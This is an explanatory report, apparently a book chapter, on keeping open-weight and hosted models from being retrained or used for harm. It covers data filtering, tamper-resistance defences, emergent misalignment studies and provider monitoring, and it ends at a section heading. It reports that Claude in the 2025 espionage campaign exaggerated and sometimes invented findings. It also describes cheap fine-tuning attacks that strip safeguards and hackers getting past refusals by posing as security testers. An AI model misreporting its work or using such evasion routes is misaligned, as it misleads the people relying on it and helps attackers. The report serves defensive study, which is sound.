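Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so to make a protection survive retraining, a developer has to either keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights or train the weights to resist later changes. Researchers often measure tamper resistance, the amount of retraining a protection withstands, in training steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and a program slightly adjusts the weights.

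No known method gives permanent protection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only try to make harmful retraining too much trouble. The paper describes 16 unsolved problems in five areas: choosing training data, making models resist tampering, testing them by tampering with them, releasing them in stages, and tracing what people do with them.

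### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model that never reads about a dangerous subject stays ignorant of it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from an unfiltered collection of text. For the others, the researchers removed documents about biology relevant to weapons. Their full filter had three steps:

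1. A language model read 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and listed their key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A program searched all the training data for these terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and needed no further check.
3. A small AI classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each was to be hazardous. The filter discarded those above a set threshold.

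The third step keeps harmless documents that mention pathogens, such as advice on food hygiene. Its classifier needed less than 1% as much computing power as training the model did. But O'Brien and colleagues used this step for only one version, in a late phase of training. Otherwise they discarded every document that the second step flagged, about 8% of the main collection. They preferred removing too much to removing too little, so the models also missed much harmless science.

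Despite this loss, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On biology relevant to weapons, they did no better than chance when they had to assess each possible answer separately. Ordinary multiple-choice questions were a less reliable test, because a model could score 46% on the original set just by picking the longest answer.

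The researchers then retrained the models on the hazardous documents. After 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, the filtered models were still substantially resistant to this retraining. Protections that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, whereas retraining an ordinary model uncovers knowledge it already has. Retraining the filtered models on Wikipedia articles did not give them the hazardous knowledge, so a company that fine-tunes one for harmless purposes is less likely to weaken this protection by accident.

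Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the hazardous documents, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. Someone could therefore get round the filter by pasting in scientific papers or connecting the model to a search engine. The researchers note that a model adds little in such cases, because the person could have searched without it. This is true of looking up a fact, but a more capable model might also combine many papers or find the mistake in a failed experiment. The test used one short passage per question, so it did not measure how much a filtered model could help with such tasks.

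Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for habits such as abusiveness. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that helping with virology requires precise facts found in a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without any particular knowledge. A developer could therefore filter out weapons biology, but would need another method to stop a model from writing harassment.

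It is uncertain how well these results carry over to leading models. The test models were small, had not been trained as chatbots, and were trained on only enough text to get half the questions right on a standard test of hazardous biology. *Open Technical Problems* cites a study that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, but developers publish too little about their filters to explain why the results differ. Larger models may learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses, or work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Filters must also work in many languages, since a list of English terms will miss a paper in Chinese.

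### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the overlap with ordinary coding

Moonshot AI tried filtering on a much larger model and a different skill. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to Maier's (2026) summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot attributed some of the skill to security material in the general training data and the rest to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept the general coding tasks.

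The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. For each flaw, the model was given the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. Constantin reports Moonshot's results, including those for two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
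| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The score rose by 47.7 percentage points from one model to the next, compared with the 57.2 it would have risen without the filtering, so the filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The most likely reason is that hacking draws on the same abilities as ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program uses memory, and keep correcting its own code until it works. Removing all the training that builds these abilities would also make the model poor at coding.

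Moonshot also began filtering later in training than O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered from the start. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3 and reports cuts only to the later training. Those cuts left in place any security knowledge that K3 had already learned, and general coding practice may have made that knowledge more useful. The Kimi result therefore doesn't show how much filtering could achieve against hacking, but it does suggest that removing the obviously relevant material from later training achieves little.

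Maier reports that Moonshot wanted to keep open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability, a more modest aim than making the model harmless. According to Maier, the company said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The cuts also lowered the model's score on this test from slightly above DeepSeek's to slightly below it, so they may have achieved that aim. But a model that solves 81% of such tasks could still help an attacker a great deal, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison because only Moonshot has the unfiltered version.

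An attacker could also put security exercises back into the training. Based on Moonshot's figures, this might recover around ten points, a small gain for the effort of retraining such a large model. The capabilities of the model as published are a more serious problem.

### Training against simulated attacks

Instead of removing knowledge, a developer can try to make a model's weights hard to retrain. Researchers published the best-known method of this kind, TAR, in 2024. While training the model, the developer repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack, checks how well it worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, express the general approach as a quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

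loss = L(θ) + λR(θ′)

Here θ is the model's weights, and L(θ) is low when the model is useful and refuses harmful requests. θ′ is the weights after the simulated attack, and R(θ′) is high if that attack succeeded. The developer uses λ to set how much resistance counts relative to L(θ). If the simulated attack lasts 50 steps, the formula rewards the model for resisting those steps but doesn't directly reward it for resisting a 500-step attack.

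TAR's original evaluation overstated its durability. Zloczower and colleagues describe a later study by Qi and others, who repeated attacks on TAR and a similar defence called RepNoise. Small changes, such as a different random starting point, training software or data, overturned the original conclusions. An attacker can try all of these and keep whichever works. TAR also has drawbacks for ordinary users. O'Brien and colleagues cited findings that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks, while still resisting fine-tuning poorly. They decided against using it in their experiments because it needed a lot of computing power and was hard to get working.

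Newer defences have done little better. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed 15 methods and found two main strategies. Some methods try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn the behaviour but try to make that training ruin its general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

They tested six of the methods on four open models of about 7 or 8 billion weights. TAR was not among the six, but two of them, Booster and CTRAP, also simulate an attack during training. The researchers attacked each defended model by training small adapters on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers, making three passes through the set at each of three learning rates (how far each step moves the weights). All 72 attacks made the models more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended up almost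 exactly as harmful as an undefended one.

The defences had some partial successes. One method, VAA, kept one of the four models from becoming very harmful throughout the attack, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. But Zloczower and colleagues deliberately used a simple attack, with the same data and objective for every defence. A real attacker could study a defence and design the retraining to defeat it, so these results probably overstate how well the defences work.

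Developers cannot easily tell which method is best, because research groups test against different attacks and measure success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to solve this by testing 21 open-weight models against a shared set of nine attacks, including harmless fine-tuning and attacks in several languages. A shared set makes it harder for researchers to choose an attack that their own defence happens to survive.

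### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. They appeal to developers because they avoid the cost of training a new one.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a leading method that trains small adapters on one collection of harmless text and one of hazardous text. The adapters preserve the model's internal calculations for harmless text but push them in an unrelated direction for hazardous text, so that the model can no longer use its knowledge of the hazardous material. The researchers also tried a version that disturbed the model's internal calculations during training to provoke the unwanted answers, and the results were broadly similar.

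| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on hazardous biology, with no tampering | Protects | Protects |
| Retraining on harmless text | Protects | Fails quickly |
| Retraining on hazardous documents | Protects substantially after 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| A passage with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Protects |
| Hazardous retraining and a passage in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

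The two methods perform about equally well when a developer tests the model before any retraining. But circuit breaking failed after the model was retrained on Wikipedia articles, so a user could remove the protection by accident, without any hazardous data. The hazardous knowledge was evidently still in the weights, as it is after refusal training.

Circuit breaking is still useful alongside filtering, because it stops a model from using hazardous passages in its prompt. Models with both protections also resisted misleading prompts and direct interference with their internal calculations better than models with only one.

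O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, hoping it would displace accurate knowledge. They had an AI model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and retraining on the false documents often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess some answers correctly.

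*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in another unlearning method, MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text. Retraining on about half a million tokens reversed most of the effect. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text to attack their filtered models.

### Training removable modules

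Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to use it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology and another without it, but every extra version would need its own expensive training run. Roland and colleagues, from AE Studio and Anthropic, developed a cheaper method called GRAM that keeps selected subjects in separate parts of a single model.

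Most language models consist of many layers of calculation. GRAM adds small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on general text, its main part learns as usual. When it trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns, but the main part learns only some of the time. This steers specialised knowledge into the module. The relevant calculation in each layer is then:

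output = main part + m₁ × virology module + m₂ × cybersecurity module + …

Each m is 1 if the developer includes that module and 0 otherwise. A developer could host the complete model for approved biologists and publish the weights with the virology module deleted. People who downloaded those weights could not switch the module back on, because it would not be in the files.

The researchers measured a model's knowledge of a subject by how well it predicted text on that subject, compared with an ordinary model at different points in training. A score of 1 means that it predicts as well as the ordinary model did at the end of training, and 0.6 means as well as it did 60% of the way through. They first tested a tiny model trained on children's stories, and treated topics such as alien encounters as the sensitive subjects. When they kept a topic's module, the score averaged 0.95. When they removed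 the module for stories about deadlines, the score for that topic fell to 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without those stories. A model that scores 0.6 can still know little about the topic itself, because it can predict much of any story just by knowing English.

They then trained models with 800 million weights on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing modules worked about as well as filtering, with little loss of general ability, and one training run produced versions that would otherwise have needed five runs. The modules also worked in combination, so four of them could give 16 versions of the model. A simpler alternative, training on filtered data and then adding a LoRA adapter for each subject, did about as well with one adapter switched on but worse with several.

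GRAM had a clearer advantage when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, a realistic test because no filter recognises every hazardous document. A filtered model learned from the unlabelled documents and scored 0.85 on subjects it was supposed to lack, while GRAM scored 0.60. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in virology, most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers also goes into that module, so deleting the module removes it.

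The evidence on retraining is much thinner. Roland and colleagues attacked GRAM with the same half a million tokens that defeated MaxEnt, and it resisted about as well as filtering did. They warn that a larger attack would probably restore some of the knowledge even in filtered models. The test is too small to show whether GRAM would withstand anything close to 10,000 steps of retraining.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module left them further behind ordinary models of the same size. But Roland and colleagues add that the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. This absolute level matters to a developer because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough, even if an unrestricted one would be better. Nobody yet knows whether the separation would survive the later training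 that turns a model into a chatbot. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products and is unsure whether it ever will.

The method also doesn't solve the problem Moonshot ran into. If a skill depends on abilities the model needs for other work, those abilities will stay in the main part. Deleting a cybersecurity module might remove specialist knowledge of known flaws, but probably not the general programming ability that helped K3.1 Pro exploit them. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible in such cases, whatever the method.

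### What it costs to undo a protection

On current evidence, most protections that developers add after the main training last a few hundred steps at best, while filtering has lasted about 10,000. These numbers are only a rough guide because they depend on the model, the data and the size of each step. O'Brien and colleagues did not find the point at which filtering fails completely, but their attack was larger than any they found in comparable studies.

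Even 10,000 steps of the attack cost little. They took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or about $140 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour. At that price, 500 steps would cost about $7. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 15 times as many weights for each token, so the same 10,000 steps might cost around $2,000. The real figure would be higher, because the attacker would need many more chips at once to hold the whole model, but it would still be a small expense for a criminal group or a government.

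Good training data may cost more. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on a ready-made research collection. The collection and its tests had cost over $200,000 to produce. They estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on similar material and would need help from experts. Dangerous documents would probably be harder to obtain than this fairly harmless substitute. A filtered model could therefore stop a novice who has a rented computer but no knowledge of biology, but it would be much less of an obstacle to a funded team with a biologist. The team would also pay for the data only once, since it could reuse it on the next model, and it could post the retrained weights for others.

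An attacker might not need 10,000 steps either. Both retraining a filtered model and putting the relevant papers in its prompt, when done together, defeated every protection that O'Brien and colleagues tried, including filtering combined with circuit breaking. A developer that relies on filtering to justify an open release should judge the model by how much help it gives under this combined attack.

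## Fine-tuning through the provider's own service

A provider that hosts fine-tuning can check the training data and the retrained model, but some harmful data looks ordinary enough to pass. Few providers offer this service for their best models.

### From upload to use

Suppose the clinic wants to fine-tune a hosted model on its corrected Swahili conversations. Providers differ in the details, but a typical job has five steps.

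1. **Upload.** The clinic sends the provider a file of patients' questions, each with the answer it wants. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The provider decides who can open an account and which models they can train, but it may still admit someone with a false identity.
2. **Screening.** The provider scans the file for harmful content. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4o and GPT-4, describes a check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the check finds content above a set severity, the job fails. A file full of threats would probably fail, but a file full of wrong drug doses could pass, because a wrong dose looks much like a right one.
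3. **Training.** The provider trains a private copy of the model, often by adding a small adapter. The clinic can choose a few settings but can't take the weights. Even harmless examples can weaken the model's refusals at this point.
4. **Testing.** OpenAI tests the retrained model in 13 categories of harm, including harassment, self-harm and advice on committing crimes, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model. These tests can reveal damage that nobody could see in the data, but they cover only a tiny part of what users might ask, so they can miss rare bad behaviour.
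5. **Serving.** The clinic's software sends questions to the new model on the provider's servers. The provider can filter requests and answers, keep logs and suspend the model. Its filters may miss a wrong dose for the same reason the screening did.

The checks can also block legitimate customers. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected clean training data as unsafe without explaining what was wrong. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer repeated an earlier job with the same data and settings, and the new model failed safety tests that the first had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem. These individual complaints don't show how often false alarms happen, but a clinic that needed to update its assistant quickly could not rely on passing the checks again.

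Microsoft keeps only the final result of its tests, which is whether the customer can deploy the model. This limits how much sensitive material the company stores, but the record doesn't show how close a model came to failing.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned several models on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, with no warning to the user. They then asked the models about subjects other than programming.

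According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models started giving toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected to illustrate the effect, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and about 6% of the time on a wider set of questions they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

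The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Neither dataset made the models misbehave on other subjects. The teaching version is the more informative comparison because its code was as flawed as the code in the main experiment. The difference was that the user knew about the flaws, whereas in the main experiment the model learned to give insecure code to someone who expected good code.

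Other kinds of bad advice can have the same effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. This suggests that a badly corrupted medical file could cause problems well beyond medicine. It doesn't show that a few mistakes in the clinic's file would do the same, because the training sets contained only bad advice.

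Researchers have proposed two main explanations. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in the model's internal calculations that they linked to a "toxic persona". On this account, the model learned how malicious characters talk during its original training, and the bad examples push it towards talking like one. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the behaviour to the weakening of earlier safety training. The experiment with teaching examples fits the persona explanation better, since similar code and a similar amount of training did not produce the effect. But both could be partly right, because training that strengthens a malicious persona may also weaken the earlier safety training.

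These experiments show that screening examples for obvious harm isn't enough. GPT-4o's weights were not public, so Betley and colleagues had to train it through OpenAI's service, which accepted the insecure code. None of the four categories in Microsoft's data check would cover such code. A provider could add a scanner for security flaws, but spotting bad medical or financial advice would take different expertise. Researchers have also found that people can deliberately evade data screening.

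Testing the retrained model is more promising, because the problem shows up in its answers whatever the training data was about. The provider would have to ask about many subjects and set a strict limit on failures, since a model that misbehaves 6% of the time could pass a lenient test. OpenAI doesn't say in its guide how many failures it allows, and none of its 13 categories specifically covers deceiving users. If a test finds the problem, the provider may be able to repair the model. Wang and colleagues largely restored good behaviour by training on a few hundred harmless examples.

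### What customers can fine-tune in late 2026

Four large companies offer fine-tuning of closed models, but mostly of older or smaller ones.

| Provider | Closed language models available | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers only, with no new jobs from 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Approval needed for GPT-5. GPT-4o models for current customers only |
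| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite | No Gemini 4 model announced for fine-tuning |
| Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku and several of Amazon's Nova models | No newer Claude model on its mid-2026 list |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. According to its *Deprecations* page, since 2 July 2026 it has refused new jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini to shut down on 23 October. OpenAI says it is retiring these older models to improve reliability and simplify the choice for developers. The page gives no reason for closing the fine-tuning service, so the closure is not evidence that the company found fine-tuning too dangerous.

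Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and in May it announced reinforcement fine-tuning of a newer model, GPT-5, for approved customers (Microsoft, 2026). With this method, the customer supplies tasks without finished answers, along with a way to score the model's attempts. The provider therefore can't learn much by screening the training examples and has to consider what the scoring rewards.

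Google is expanding its fine-tuning service, but only for its faster and cheaper models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record that fine-tuning became generally available for three such models in October and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Google also released four Gemini 4 models in October and November, but its announcements don't mention fine-tuning for any of them.

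Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers the only Claude model that customers can fine-tune, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. At launch, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* described the service as the only fully managed way to fine-tune Claude. In mid-2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed no other Claude model.

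A year earlier, customers could fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, according to a late-2025 comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. OpenAI and Anthropic already excluded their most capable models from fine-tuning.

A provider that excludes its strongest models from fine-tuning limits what a malicious customer can gain from the service. But legitimate customers who need a strong model they can adapt then turn to open-weight models, and nobody has to test the fine-tuned versions.

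### Services that fine-tune open-weight models

Customers can also pay a company such as Google or Amazon to fine-tune an open-weight model on the company's machines. In February 2026, AWS added reinforcement fine-tuning for OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen models (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning*, 2026). Specialist companies offer a wider choice. Tinker, the service from Thinking Machines, started in October 2025 with 14 models and has since added more than 20, including versions of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. The models range from 4 billion to 1 trillion weights, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026).

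Tinker gives customers much more control than OpenAI does. A customer writes the training program and runs it on their own computer. The program instructs Tinker's machines to perform steps such as calculating corrections and updating the weights. Because the customer can change the data and the scoring during training, the company behind Tinker can't rely on checking one complete file beforehand, although it could check the data as it arrives.

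Some services let customers download the trained weights or adapter. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises "custom models you own". A downloaded model is beyond the service's control, like any other open-weight copy, and the customer can retrain it after it has passed a safety test. An adapter is small enough to share easily, and anyone with the public base model can use it.

Screening still has some value before the download. Retraining a model with a trillion weights takes hardware that most criminals don't have, and these services rent it out by the job. If a service turned away a suspicious customer, the customer would have to find the hardware elsewhere. Refusing to retrain a small model would achieve much less, because the customer could download the original and train it on a home computer.

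If the customer leaves the model on the service, the host keeps nearly the same controls over that copy as OpenAI has over a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, but it has none over other copies.

### Convenience and dependence

The main benefit of hosted fine-tuning is that a customer can adapt a model without buying hardware or hiring people to run it. It is most useful for behaviour that is hard to describe in a prompt. Google Cloud gives the example of summarising a chat while replacing each speaker's name with a numbered label. The clinic might want short answers in everyday Swahili that always end by telling the patient when to see a nurse. A few dozen good examples could teach the model this better than a page of instructions, and the clinic would no longer have to send those instructions with every question.

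Light fine-tuning has limits for more specialised work. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, an information company, began by training small adapters for commercial models. The models improved at the tasks they were trained for but got worse at others. The company now starts with an open-weight model, continues its general training on company data, and then fine-tunes it in several stages. It could not have done all this through a service that only accepts a file of examples.

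Open weights can also be better for a narrow task that a company runs constantly. Airbnb needed to check listings and other content for violations of its payment policy within 200 milliseconds, thousands of times a minute. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha report that a fine-tuned open model with about 2 billion effective weights matched leading models on this task at roughly 1% of the cost. Both work for Airbnb and tested a model built with the company's own system, but the model's small size makes the saving plausible. A clinic that handles a few hundred messages a day would save much less and might not have anyone to maintain the machine that runs the model.

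Customers of hosted fine-tuning also depend on the provider's plans. In the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a business using a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked what it could move to before the model's planned shutdown on 17 June 2026. At the time, Google offered no Gemini 3 model for fine-tuning. According to Google Cloud's release notes, Google opened a fine-tuning preview for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a much smaller model, on 20 May, and one for Gemini 3.5 Flash on 22 June, five days after the planned shutdown.

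Providers can soften such changes, but the decision remains theirs. In February 2026, Microsoft let existing customers continue training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, as its employee davevoutila (2026) announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*.

A clinic that chooses hosted fine-tuning can reduce its dependence on the provider by keeping its training examples and a separate set of test questions. If the provider withdraws the model, the clinic can train a replacement, open or closed, on the examples and use the questions to check whether it is safe and accurate enough for patients.

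## What providers can detect when they host the model

Providers have caught spies, fraudsters and rival AI developers by monitoring requests to the models they host. They caught some only after serious harm had been done, and outsiders can't tell how many they missed.

### How monitoring works

A popular service handles too many requests for people to read, so the first check is automatic. Classifiers, which are usually smaller AI models, score each request and each answer for signs of a particular kind of harm. If the score is high enough, the system can block the answer, pass the request to a weaker model or flag the exchange for review. Scoring answers as well as requests helps when an innocent-looking request produces a dangerous answer.

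Some misuse shows up only across many exchanges, so providers also look at patterns in an account's activity and at metadata, which is information about requests other than their content, such as where they come from. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company uses metadata to link suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, so that it can act against them all together. If an account seems to be reselling access or operating from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, the company can demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide proof.

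Investigators take over the serious cases and can warn victims, the authorities and other companies. Warning other companies matters because offenders often use several services at once. In April 2026, Anthropic found an app studio in China running more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, Claude had played over 4,700 invented people on the apps, in conversations with at least 25,000 users. The studio also used other developers' models to edit pictures and suggest replies. Anthropic banned the accounts, told those developers what it had found, and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps had passed their reviews.

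### Why rare misuse is hard to find

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. Its classifier flags 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. A slower, more capable model then checks the flagged requests and upholds the flag on 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

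| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | about 50,000 | 1 in 527 |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 86 | about 500 | 1 in 7 |

If each request took a person ten minutes, the provider would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers to review everything the classifier flagged. The second check would reduce that to 12 or 13, but the provider would miss 14 harmful requests instead of five. The second check would help less if it tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier.

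Persistent misuse is easier to detect than isolated misuse. Suppose a classifier flags a tenth of an attacker's requests and, on average, one in 200 of an ordinary user's. After 200 requests each, the attacker's account has 20 flags and the ordinary account has about one. A provider can therefore catch a long hacking campaign even if its classifier misses most of the individual steps. This works less well against someone who needs only a few dangerous answers, and a legitimate security company may collect as many flags as the attacker.

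People still have to decide the difficult cases. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write that one of the main barriers to monitoring is the difficulty of expanding human review as quickly as companies expand their services. Their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with experts from government, companies and universities.

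### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into organisations' computers with little human help. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

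The hackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to standard security-testing tools. Several copies of Claude then searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they found. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan.

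Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the hackers claimed to be security professionals testing their clients' defences, and each task looked legitimate by itself. The sustained activity eventually exposed them. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several every second, which is more than a human team could have made.

During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so the hackers may have kept using other accounts for part of that time. The company also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

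By then, a handful of break-ins had succeeded. At one technology company, the hackers had Claude search databases, extract information and sort it by its value to intelligence services. Anthropic also found signs that the group had given other teams continuing access to some networks. Banning the accounts stopped the group from using Claude through them, but the victims still had to remove the intruders from their own networks, so the warnings may have mattered as much as the bans.

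For most of the 30 targets, Anthropic did not confirm a break-in. Monitoring was only part of the reason, because Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check everything. Anthropic did not publish the campaign's start date, so outsiders can't calculate how long it went unnoticed. But if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider would have seen the requests, and the targets would have had to discover the attack from their own systems.

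### What monitoring caught in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, weapons and biology. The company found that attackers ranging from state services to individuals had adopted the method used in the 2025 campaign. One operation, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its operator also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Criminals connected with the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company.

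In these hacking cases, Anthropic stopped the accounts after the thefts, but monitoring can also work earlier. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The work was meant for a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further and found an unauthorised platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude. It banned the accounts and warned other developers and the authorities, but the operator regained access within days.

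The filters on stronger models also pushed some users towards weaker ones. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only on Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked this work on the others. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mainly clerical help. Apart from one distillation case, the company found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This is encouraging, but Fable had been public only since June, and any misuse that Anthropic missed would not appear in its report.

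### What outsiders can check

Security companies can check parts of these accounts. Anthropic published web and network addresses used in some of the 2026 cases, which others can compare with their own records. Microsoft had also described one of the suspected Russian operation's methods in July. Anthropic published no technical traces like these with its account of the 2025 campaign, so outsiders could check much less of it.

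Outsiders can't tell from these reports what share of misuse a provider catches. Anthropic, for example, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automatic safeguards and investigators identified them. Readers don't know how many similar accounts went undetected, so they can't judge whether 832 is a large or small share of the total. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish and has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work.

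Better reporting would help, but Rao and colleagues found that the field has no settled definition of an AI incident and that each public incident database uses its own criteria. Providers can't simply publish their logs, because these contain personal data and business secrets. A trusted auditor could measure the share of misuse a provider misses more directly, by sending simulated misuse through ordinary accounts and counting how much of it the provider detected.

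### Privacy, disguised misuse and false refusals

Some businesses pay for contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their requests. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't later review a series of requests that each looked harmless on its own. The virus researchers' platform used such a service. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off in which summaries that protect users' privacy also hide details an investigator might need. Anthropic keeps records for 30 days for its strongest models, which makes investigations easier but gives customers less privacy.

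Keeping records doesn't help much if the requests look legitimate. Claude's conversations on the dating apps read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed that the user believed they were talking to a person. Scientific work can be both useful and dangerous. Two researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, mainly for medical purposes. Anthropic designed its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, so it let most of this work through, as intended. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably judge an expert's intentions, and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities.

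Providers have more difficulty knowing who is using a model when access is resold or stolen. One account in Anthropic's report served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so the provider saw their requests mixed together under a single false identity. In another case, a criminal used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks. Checking the company's identity would not have prevented this, because the company was a genuine customer.

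A provider that responds by blocking more requests will also block more legitimate ones. For example, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack on their company.

### Distillation and the advisory of September 2026

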